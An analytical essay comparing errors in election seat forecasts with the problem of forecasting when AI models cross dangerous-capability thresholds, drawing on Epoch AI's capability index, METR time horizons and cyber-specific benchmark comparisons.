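The 1997 election is the classic example of the simple rules failing. Using the true national votes, uniform swing predicted 28 seats for the Liberal Democrats and proportional swing predicted 29. They won 46, although their national vote had fallen. Uniform swing also predicted 42 seats too many for the Conservatives and 23 too few for Labour. Since the vote figures were correct, all of this error came from converting votes into seats.

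How votes moved in a seat depended on which party could beat the local Conservative. Curtice reports in *So How Well Did We Do?* that in 80 seats where the Liberal Democrats had been second to the Conservatives and less than 30 points behind, their vote rose by an average of 1.9 points and Labour's by 6.5. In 181 seats contested mainly between the Conservatives and Labour, the Liberal Democrat vote fell by 3.0 points and Labour's rose by 13.0. Some voters had switched tactically, and the Liberal Democrats had also spent up to four years building up their campaigns in target seats.

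Election specialists knew that local campaigning could matter, but a panel of 20 of them assembled by Reuters predicted, on average, a Labour majority of 92. The actual majority was 179. In *Confessions of an errant tipster*, Crewe (1997), who was on the panel, called the assumption of uniform swing "our main error" in underestimating the majority, and calculated that a uniform swing would have produced a majority of 129. By that figure, the assumption accounts for 50 of the 87 seats by which the panel missed. The rest presumably came from expecting a Conservative recovery that did not happen.

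In 2015 the problem was the forecast of the national vote. The seat errors in Hanretty and colleagues' model, summed across all parties, came to 110, a total that counts each seat given to the wrong party twice. The Conservatives won a majority, which happened in none of the model's 2,000 simulations. The results for all three traditional main parties fell outside its 90% intervals.

The model's method of turning votes into seats still worked well. With the true national votes as input, its constituency estimates had a root-mean-square error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.8 for uniform swing. The forecasters had predicted that the polls would understate the Conservatives, but not by as much as they did. The model predicted the right winner in 570 of 632 seats. Betting markets also got 570 right, but gave their wrong picks lower probabilities than the model gave its own.

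### Britain in 2024

Survation's final forecast for the 2024 UK general election gave Labour 470 seats, with a 95% interval from 439 to 500. Labour won 411 of the seats the model covered. The day after the vote, Hanretty (2024) found in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* that the model had estimated Labour's vote share at 40.7%, when the actual share was 34.7%. The model had also given Labour almost no chance of winning fewer than the 418 seats it won in 1997.

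Hanretty then reweighted the survey data to match the true national votes and ran the model again, which gave Labour 406 seats. About 64 seats of the original error had therefore come from misestimating the national vote, and the step from votes to seats was wrong by only 5 in the other direction. The rerun slightly overstates how well the model can forecast, since no forecaster has the true vote beforehand, but it clearly separates the two sources of error.

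Other forecasters made the same error as Survation. *Election prediction models* compared 13 models that forecast individual constituencies, and all of them gave Labour too many seats. Their totals ran from 418 to 516, against 412 in the final count. An average of all 13 would have been 449, less accurate than eight of the individual models. Averaging couldn't cancel out the overestimates because no model had underestimated Labour's seats. According to the British Polling Council's *Polling Lessons from 2024*, most pollsters had overestimated Labour's vote, by more than at any election since 1979.

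Britain Predicts came closest to Labour's seat total, overestimating it by only six, but it named the wrong winner in 80 constituencies. It predicted that Labour would win 33 seats it lost and lose 26 it won, so most of those mistakes cancelled out in the total. YouGov overestimated Labour's total by 19 but named the wrong winner in only 53 constituencies. YouGov was therefore more useful to a candidate wondering about one seat, even though Britain Predicts was the better guide to the size of the majority.

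In twelve constituencies, every model predicted the wrong winner. Independent candidates with largely Muslim support won or affected the result in several of these, which a model based on national patterns was unlikely to predict.

### Two later elections

Later elections repeated the pattern of 2024, with the error in the other direction. In Australia in 2025, YouGov projected that Labor would win 53% of the vote after preferences, with a central estimate of 84 seats. Labor won 55.2% and 94 of the 150 seats, according to the Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election*.

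*Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported an early projection that the Democrats would win the national vote for the US House in November 2026 by about 13 points. The final polling average had them ahead by 8.9. That gap of about 4 points in the lead is an error of about 2 points in each party's share, because one party's loss is the other's gain. *Who will win the midterms?* (Stanton, 2026) collected the final forecasts, which included 235 Democratic seats from *The Economist*, 239 from Sabato's Crystal Ball and 241 from Decision Desk HQ. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reported that the Democrats had 260 seats by 4 December, with two races still uncalled.

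| Election and party | Error in vote share | Error in seats | Points of seats per point of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain 2024, Labour (Survation) | 6.0 points too high | 59 too high, of 632 | 1.6 |
| Australia 2025, Labor (YouGov) | 2.2 points too low | 10 too low, of 150 | 3.0 |
| US House 2026, Democrats (polling average, three seat forecasts) | About 2 points too low | 19 to 25 too low, of 435 | 2 to 3 |

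The last column is only a rough guide, especially for the United States, where the vote and seat forecasts come from different sources. But the ratios are close to the swing ratios that Tufte and others estimated from election results. The seat forecasts missed by about as much as one would expect from the errors in the vote forecasts.

Hardly anyone remembers the American forecasts as a failure, because they got the majority right. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compares eight forecasters and markets, which had put the Democrats' chance of winning the House between 84% and 98%. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) cites two estimates that the Democrats needed a lead of about 4 points to win half the seats. The polls put their lead about 5 points above that threshold. Forecasters were right about the majority partly because the polls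 underestimated the Democrats' lead. An equal error in the other direction would have left the Democrats less than a point above the threshold, with control of the House in doubt.

### What cancels and what does not

A forecast for one district can be wrong because the whole country voted differently from the polls, which is a shared error, or because the district departed from the national pattern, which is a local deviation. Let *e* be the standard deviation of the shared error and σ that of the local deviations. If the local deviations are independent of one another, the average error over *n* districts has a standard deviation of

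√(e² + σ²/n).

If the shared national error *e* is 2 percentage points and the district error σ is 4, the typical error is 4.5 points for one district and 2.0 points for the average of 650 districts. Adding more districts can't bring it below 2, because they all share the national error. A forecast can get the seat total about right even if it names the wrong winner in many districts, since district errors mostly cancel out. An error in the national vote can make the total badly wrong, along with the forecasts for many close seats.

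Forecasters can easily overlook that local deviations from the national swing cancel out in the seat total only if they have nothing to do with how close a seat is. In *Uniform swing, RIP* (2014), Peter Kellner, then president of YouGov, explained that constituencies can move by different amounts as long as the deviations are symmetrical, so that seats that unexpectedly stay put offset seats that unexpectedly change hands. In 1997 the deviations were lopsided. The national swing from the Conservatives to Labour was 10.5 points, according to Crewe, but 12.1 in the 80 most marginal seats, where the parties had concentrated their efforts.

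A shared error is also difficult to correct in advance. British polls have tended to overstate Labour, so a forecaster might subtract a few points from the party's share. American pollsters tried something similar. They had underestimated Donald Trump's support at three presidential elections, and nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 adjusted their samples by party or past vote. The 2026 polls then underestimated the Democrats, and Rothschild says the corrections may have contributed.

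After 2015, Hanretty and colleagues decided to focus on estimating the likely size of polling errors, without trying to predict their direction. That seems the better policy, but it is evidently hard to follow, since Survation's 2024 model was again too confident.

### Why uniform swing survives its obituaries

Five months before the 2015 election, Kellner argued that uniform swing no longer worked. Labour was one point ahead in YouGov's polls, which uniform swing turned into a lead of 48 seats and a narrow majority. But the Scottish National Party was far ahead of Labour in Scotland, and treating Scotland separately gave Labour 31 fewer seats there and 11 more in England and Wales. New members of Parliament also tended to do about two points better than average when they first sought re-election, and most of the Conservatives in Labour's target seats were new. Kellner estimated that this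 would save the Conservatives around 20 seats. With both corrections, the two parties were level. The deviations from uniform swing would not cancel out because they all occurred where they hurt Labour.

By 2024 Kellner was criticising MRP because its swings were not uniform enough. Hanretty agrees that British swings have historically been closer to uniform than to proportional, though there is "no canonical reference" for this. Hanretty also credits uniform swing with "a tremendous record in predicting seat outcomes".

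The long-run evidence supports that view. In *Yes, Prime Minister*, Lebo and Norpoth (2011) compared a national version of uniform swing with a model in which the influence of a party's previous seat total fades over time, using 26 elections from 1910 to 2005. Their model's typical error was 31 seats for the Conservatives and 19 for their main rivals, only slightly smaller than the 34 and 21 for uniform swing. Both models had been fitted to these same elections, which makes the small improvement even less impressive.

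The 2024 results are harder to interpret. From Survation's own vote estimates, uniform swing gave Labour 379 seats, 32 below the result, while the full MRP model was 59 above it. Uniform swing was closer on Labour's seat total, the most important number, because it underestimated how many seats Labour's votes would win, which partly offset the polls' overestimate of those votes. It also gave the Conservatives 195 seats when they won 121, and its typical error in single constituencies was 7.6 points, against 5.6 for MRP.

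Some companies had adjusted their MRP estimates towards uniform swing, and Hanretty suspects that this improved their headline figures because the errors from a bad seat model offset those from a bad sample. An accurate seat total is therefore weak evidence that a method works. Constituency results are a stricter test, and MRP clearly did better than uniform swing on them. Uniform swing is still a sensible check on a complicated model when little changes between elections, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular seat will change hands.

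### Districts and capabilities

Applying this to AI relies on an analogy. The table below pairs each part of an election forecast with its nearest counterpart in a forecast of capability thresholds.

| Elections | AI capabilities |
|---|---|
| National vote share | Aggregate index, such as the ECI |
| District | One capability, such as helping novices make biological weapons |
| Swing since the last election | Progress on the index since the last model |
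| Winning line | Threshold location, τ |
| Marginal district | Capability near its threshold |
| Uniform swing | Assuming that every capability advances in step with the index |
| Shared error in the polls | Error in the index, or in its forecast growth, that affects every capability |
| Local deviation | One capability running ahead of the index or behind it |
| Seat total | Number of thresholds crossed, which is rarely the question |

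The comparison with elections is weakest at the winning line, because a two-party race has a fixed line of 50%, while the capability threshold τ has to be estimated. With more parties, the winning share is lower and can change. Miori and Green's *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* shows that votes for Reform UK reduced the share Labour needed to take seats in 2024. Even so, the count establishes who won, whereas a developer may still be unsure after weeks of testing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

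A forecaster using uniform swing also knows exactly how each district voted last time and only has to estimate the change. Most dangerous capabilities have no equivalent starting figure. An analyst may know that a new model scores 5 points higher on the index than its predecessor without knowing how far the predecessor was from the threshold.

With only three or four thresholds, local deviations are also unlikely to cancel out. YouGov called 92% of constituencies correctly in 2024. A forecaster with the same success rate on three independent thresholds would have a 22% chance of getting at least one wrong. The real chance would probably be higher, because YouGov's 92% includes many safe seats, while developers worry most about the thresholds their models are approaching.

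Unlike parties, which gain votes at each other's expense and can regain lost seats at the next election, capabilities can all improve together, and new models seldom lose them. A forecaster who wrongly expects a capability to cross the threshold this year may well see a later model cross it, whereas a seat forecast applies to a single election. Developers can also train for a particular capability, much as parties spend heavily in target seats. The capability may then improve faster than the index just as it nears the threshold, and the lopsided deviations of 1997 would be a better guide than the symmetrical ones that uniform swing requires.

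The shortage of past cases is probably the most serious difference. Hanretty and colleagues estimated the usual size of polling errors from eight elections and still gave too little probability to the error that occurred in 2015. Old results can also mislead. By Fisher's figures, the Democrats won 267 House seats in 1990 with a lead of 7.8 points, but only 235 in 2018 with a lead of 8.6. AI forecasters have only a few declared crossings to learn from, and companies keep revising the definitions. Forecasters therefore have to estimate both *e* and σ largely by judgement, and the election record suggests that their first guesses will be too small.

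## How a benchmark index is built, and how uncertain its values are

A model's index value is an estimate, even a year after the model's release, and it can change when researchers add results for other models. Forecasts therefore start from values that already contain some error. Epoch AI publishes its method and much of its data, so readers can roughly estimate the size of that error for the ECI.

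### One formula for every test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the logistic curve again, centred on the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50%, and a larger slope makes scores rise faster with capability around that point.

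A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the current number of benchmarks as 41. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any straight-line rise in the index over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

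An invented example shows how the method handles missing scores. Model A took only an easy benchmark, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

Assume for simplicity that both slopes are 1. (With real data the computer estimates them too.) Turning the formula round gives

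C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where *p* is the score. A score of 50% means that the model is level with the benchmark, 73% puts it 1 unit above, 88% puts it 2 above, and 27% puts it 1 below. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, A is at 0 and B is at 2. B is also 1 unit below the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is at 3 and C is at 4. C is therefore 4 units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. The formula also fills the gaps in the table: A should score about 5% on the hard benchmark, and C about 98% on the easy one.

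Everything in this example depends on B. Real data contain many such links, which imply slightly different values, and the fit is a compromise between them.

### What the numbers mean

Only *C* − *D* enters the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. So would multiplying them all by 5 and dividing every slope by 5. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C are the anchors in the example, A is at 130, B at 140, C at 150 and the hard benchmark at 145, and both slopes become 0.2. On the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

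An ECI of 150 alone therefore can't tell us what a model can do, and GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores are more informative. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Changes in the speed of progress are also meaningful. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, the trend for reasoning models would double from 14 points a year to 28, and the older trend would double from 6 to 12, so the ratio between them would be the same.

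Such a change is harder to estimate than to define. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady, and a method for detecting accelerations still reported one 38% of the time on average.

### Link curves

The formula gives a benchmark's link curve from its estimated difficulty and slope. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing code, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

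| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A link curve is steepest at 50%, where each index point adds *α*/4 to the expected score. That is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and just over 5 on ARC-AGI. If a forecaster overestimates a model's index by 3 points in this region, the predicted score will be too high by about 6 percentage points on WeirdML and 15 on ARC-AGI.

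A steep proxy test is difficult to forecast for a particular model, but its result stays in doubt for less time. With the index rising 14 points a year, leading models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months, but would take two and a half years to do so on WeirdML.

No single benchmark can distinguish between models across the whole history of AI. In an early version of the ECI, Epoch AI placed the original GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on the much harder OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, at about 150, scored 91% on OTIS and 27% on the even harder FrontierMath. By then, GSM8K could no longer separate the best models, but FrontierMath scores could still rise a long way.

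A link curve gives only the average benchmark score for each index value. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.1 and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an index value of 138.6, but Opus scored 40% on OTIS and Flash scored 73%. Epoch AI warns that the shaded bands around its curves show the uncertainty in the average, so individual models can fall well outside them.

### Why one number works at all

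A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The index's correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, although some agreement is inevitable because the index is built from those benchmarks.

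These figures probably make the benchmarks look more alike than they are for forecasting. Suppose researchers test nine models, three from each of three years, on two benchmarks. Every newer model beats every older one on both benchmarks, but within each year the two benchmarks rank the three models in opposite orders. The rank correlation across all nine is 0.80, even though every pair of models from the same year is ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. A developer deciding about a new model usually compares it with others from the past few months, and the correlation among those may be much lower.

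Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have an underlying general ability, or companies may work on many subjects separately and make sure that each release improves on all of them. Under the second explanation, a company could weaken one subject's correlation with the rest by stopping work on it or working much harder on it. This seems especially likely for dangerous capabilities, since a developer might withhold training data on biology while training intensively on computer security.

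### Where the errors come from

An index's values depend on which benchmarks it includes. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, but at 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering alone, so a different mix could move its score by several points. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The choice of benchmarks can also alter the apparent trend. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three measures, but not in an index built from WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so Epoch AI might have missed a real acceleration.

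Refitting the index changes the values of old models, commonly by around a point. Epoch AI's value for Gemini 3 Pro had fallen from 154.0 to 153.1 by September 2026. Between the early version of the index and September 2026, Grok 4 rose from 145.9 to 146.9 and GPT-4.5 from 136.5 to 137.6. The Chinese model Kimi K2 rose much further, from 134.9 to 140.6, and its original value is now below its 90% interval of 137.4 to 142.4. New scores and new benchmarks contributed to these changes, but whatever the cause, they affect any forecaster who recorded a threshold's location using the old values. The three-point difference between the two published scores for Astra may have a similar origin, since Epoch AI changed its statistical method in early November.

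Saturation makes each benchmark less informative about the strongest models. The error in a capability estimate is the error in the score divided by the steepness of the link curve at that score. If scores on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope typically miss the middle of the curve by 5 percentage points, a single score of 50% gives a model's capability to within about 1 index point. Epoch AI assumes that the scatter shrinks near the top, but the curve flattens faster, so the error in capability grows to 2.2 index points at a score of 95% and 4.8 at 99%.

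A perfect score is worse, because the formula would need infinite capability to produce it. Epoch AI therefore replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies that the model's capability is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. With a limit of 99%, the gap would be 22 points. Scores on other benchmarks bring the final estimate closer to a sensible value, but Tim H (2026) argued in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit still affects the index. Mistakes in a benchmark's official answers can make a model look less capable than it is. If 5% of the answers are wrong, even a flawless model scores about 95%, which on the same curve implies a capability only 14 points above the difficulty.

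Companies can also train their models towards the benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to the SAT. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively. It doesn't estimate the effect in index points, which would be hard without a good measure of what the models can do. But there is clearly a gap between the index and ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

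The test set-up can matter as much as any of this. In the early version of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a value of 138.1 when it answered without extended reasoning and 142.5 when it could use up to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to think. Its OTIS score rose from 36% to 78%. At the current trend, that 4.4-point gap in index value equals nearly four months of progress. More thinking does not always help, and GPT-5 scored slightly lower at its high reasoning setting than at medium. For a capability threshold, the relevant value is presumably the one a determined attacker with a large budget could reach, which may be higher than the published value.

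### The published intervals

Epoch AI attaches a 90% interval to nearly every value. These are from September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
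| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixed its value by definition, so the uncertainty about GPT-5 is included in the intervals of all the other models. GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval because it is close to an anchor. The best models have wider intervals because they are further from the anchors and fewer benchmarks are hard enough to test them properly. These wider intervals are a problem for threshold forecasting, which is mostly about the best models.

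Epoch AI calculated these intervals by resampling its data 500 times and refitting the index each time. It has since moved to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues reported the record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 without an interval. That model is even further from the anchors than Fable 5, so its interval should probably span at least about 171 to 177.

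An index error of 2 points has only a modest effect on a threshold forecast. If a model is 2 points above an estimated threshold and σ is 3 points without the index error, including that error lowers the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 75% to 71%.

The interval measures only how precisely the available scores determine the index, given these benchmarks and this formula. It does not account for the possibility that the benchmarks are the wrong ones, or that companies trained for them. Forecasting the score of a model that does not exist yet adds more uncertainty. In September, Epoch AI's trend implied that a record-setting model released on 3 December would score 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0, or a standard deviation of about 3.

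### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon also rises smoothly, and its unit is easy to understand. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a similar S-shaped curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of human working time in place of benchmark difficulty, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the rest. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The line implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the index was 5 points. At 14 points a year, that rule gives a doubling every 4.3 months, fairly close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026. By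 August, however, Epoch AI was saying that the correlation had been strong before METR's measurement saturated, so the old conversion may not work for the newest models.

The uncertainty looks much larger when expressed as a time horizon than as an ECI score. Extrapolating three years ahead from October 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is more than 11 times the bottom, but by their conversion the same range is only about 16 points wide on the ECI.

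### Does capability have a unit?

Critics of such measures object that capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether it is rising steadily or speeding up. The difficulty is the size of the units, not the arbitrary anchors. Celsius has an arbitrary zero too, but physicists have independent reasons to think its degrees are equal in size, and nothing comparable supports the ECI. With a slope of 0.2, moving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as 5 points, and moving from 73% to 88% counts as another 5, because of the shape of the logistic curve. A statistician could stretch the upper part of the scale and adjust every link curve to match, and the model would predict exactly the same scores, but steady progress on the old scale would become an acceleration on the new one.

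Designers usually build benchmarks for the current generation of models. If new benchmarks mostly test the kind of reasoning that companies have just begun training models to do, the index may rise faster than general capability. This could explain some of the acceleration in 2024. The steady trend on WeirdML V2 fits that explanation, but this is weak evidence because there is little early data.

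The objection matters little when judging whether one model has crossed the threshold, because a model above the threshold on one scale is above it on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. It matters more when forecasting the date of a crossing, which can change with the scale. Suppose the best models score 140, 150 and 160 in three successive years and the threshold is at 170. A straight line puts the crossing one year away. If the scores are instead converted to time horizons that double every 5 points, they might become 1, 4 and 16 hours, with the threshold at 64 hours. A straight line through the last two values then rises 12 hours a year and puts the crossing four years away.

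A forecaster can choose between these scales without knowing which one is "true", by checking which has produced a straighter trend. The time horizon rose by 3 hours in the first year and 12 in the second, so a straight line in hours had already failed, while a straight line in index points had worked. This makes it reasonable to use the ECI for forecasts a few months ahead, since its record scores have followed a fairly straight line since September 2024. But it gives little support to claims that one model is twice as capable as another, or that models advanced more in one year than in a year a decade earlier. A steady trend in the ECI also doesn't guarantee a steady trend in dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI, and a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon could stay almost flat for 20 points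 and then climb steeply over the next 5.

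## How far a general index predicts one specific capability

Two models with the same index value can differ a good deal in a particular field, just as two districts with the same past vote can swing by different amounts. A simple way to express this is

level in the field = A + d,

where *A* is the model's value on the general index and *d* is its local deviation in that field, in index points. A model with *A* = 160 and *d* = 5 in mathematics does about as well on mathematics tests as an ordinary model at 165.

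A forecaster with an estimate of *d* can add it to *A*, and the chance that the model has crossed the threshold becomes Φ((A + d − τ)/σ). Suppose the model is at 165, the threshold is at 168 and σ is 3. Ignoring the deviation gives a 16% chance. If the developer's models are usually 4 points ahead in that field, the chance is 63%. A forecaster who knows nothing about *d* has to leave it at zero and use a larger σ.

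### Indices for a single field

Epoch AI measures these deviations in mathematics, software engineering and computer security, using the method explained in *Domain-specific ECI*. For mathematics, the researchers keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and find the capability value that best fits the model's mathematics scores alone. If a model has a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, its mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model at 160, so *d* is 5. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra had a *d* of 4 in mathematics and −2 in software engineering.

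Small deviations may be noise, because a model's estimate for a field can rest on scores from only two benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, an error of 5 percentage points in one score shifts the estimate by about 2.5 index points.

The field indices also can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another over the years. If models had improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else, the general fit would give the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, so the Math ECI would still rise at about the same pace as the general index. The indices can, however, reveal a sudden jump in a field, or one company's models going from below average to above average in it.

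The general ECI contains almost no computer security benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them and refitted everything to produce the Cyber ECI. A forecast of cyber ability from the general ECI therefore relies almost entirely on results in other subjects, as do forecasts of most dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own field.

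### How far ahead Claude Mythos Preview was

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as a leap in cyber skills, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI and put Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the Cyber ECI rises 14 points a year, as the general index does, those leads equal about 8 and 3.5 points.

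A model that is ahead in everything will also be ahead in cyber, so a lead over the cyber trend is not quite the same as a local deviation. The two can be separated for GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a Cyber ECI of 162. Epoch AI had put it about 8 points above GPT-5 on the general index, at roughly 158. Its local deviation was therefore about 4 points, so most of its cyber lead seems to have been specific to cyber. Some of Mythos Preview's larger lead may have reflected general capability.

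The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, saw the same break in its own data. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, that estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data on software tasks. Until then, cyber and general software ability had advanced at nearly the same speed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above the cyber trend.

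AISI could not measure precisely how far above the old trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. When a model solves almost every task in a test, the result can show that the old trend has broken but gives little idea of the new level. AISI also said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

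Later scores don't settle whether there has been a lasting acceleration in cyber. According to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had a Cyber ECI of 171 and a general ECI of 169 by October. The 2-point gap looks like a return to normal, but Epoch AI's scaling keeps the two indices together in the long run, so a lasting acceleration might not show up in the gap. Some of the cyber scores also come from only a few tests.

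Epoch AI distinguishes two cyber capabilities, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. Its index mostly measures exploitation, where the jump was clear. The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, which Luke Emberson of Epoch AI put at more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million of model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools.

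One version of OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The weaker of the two abilities therefore determines whether a model meets the threshold, but a single cyber index may be measuring the stronger one.

### Three months behind in general, six or seven in cyber

Another measure of local deviation is how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. If the lag is longer in cyber than in general capability, open-weight models are worse at cyber than their general level would suggest. Much of the large apparent difference between the two lags in the published figures comes from when and how the researchers measured them.

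Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to match each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months (93 days) behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the Cyber ECI. In mid-October, the leading open-weight model on that index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

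This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at launch. If Kimi K3's weights came out at the end of July, as planned, it would have been almost six months behind by mid-October. In that case, the general lag on the date of the cyber study was at most about six months, and less if another open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind in cyber when it came out in mid-August.

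A fairer comparison uses the same model and counts from its release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The cyber lag is therefore 84 days longer than the general lag, or about 3 ECI points at the index's current rate of increase.

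The lag also varied by type of cyber task in an earlier comparison. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

| Field and test | Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| General, Progress Index | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
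| General, Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber, 32-step range | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Cyber, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months |
| Cyber, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

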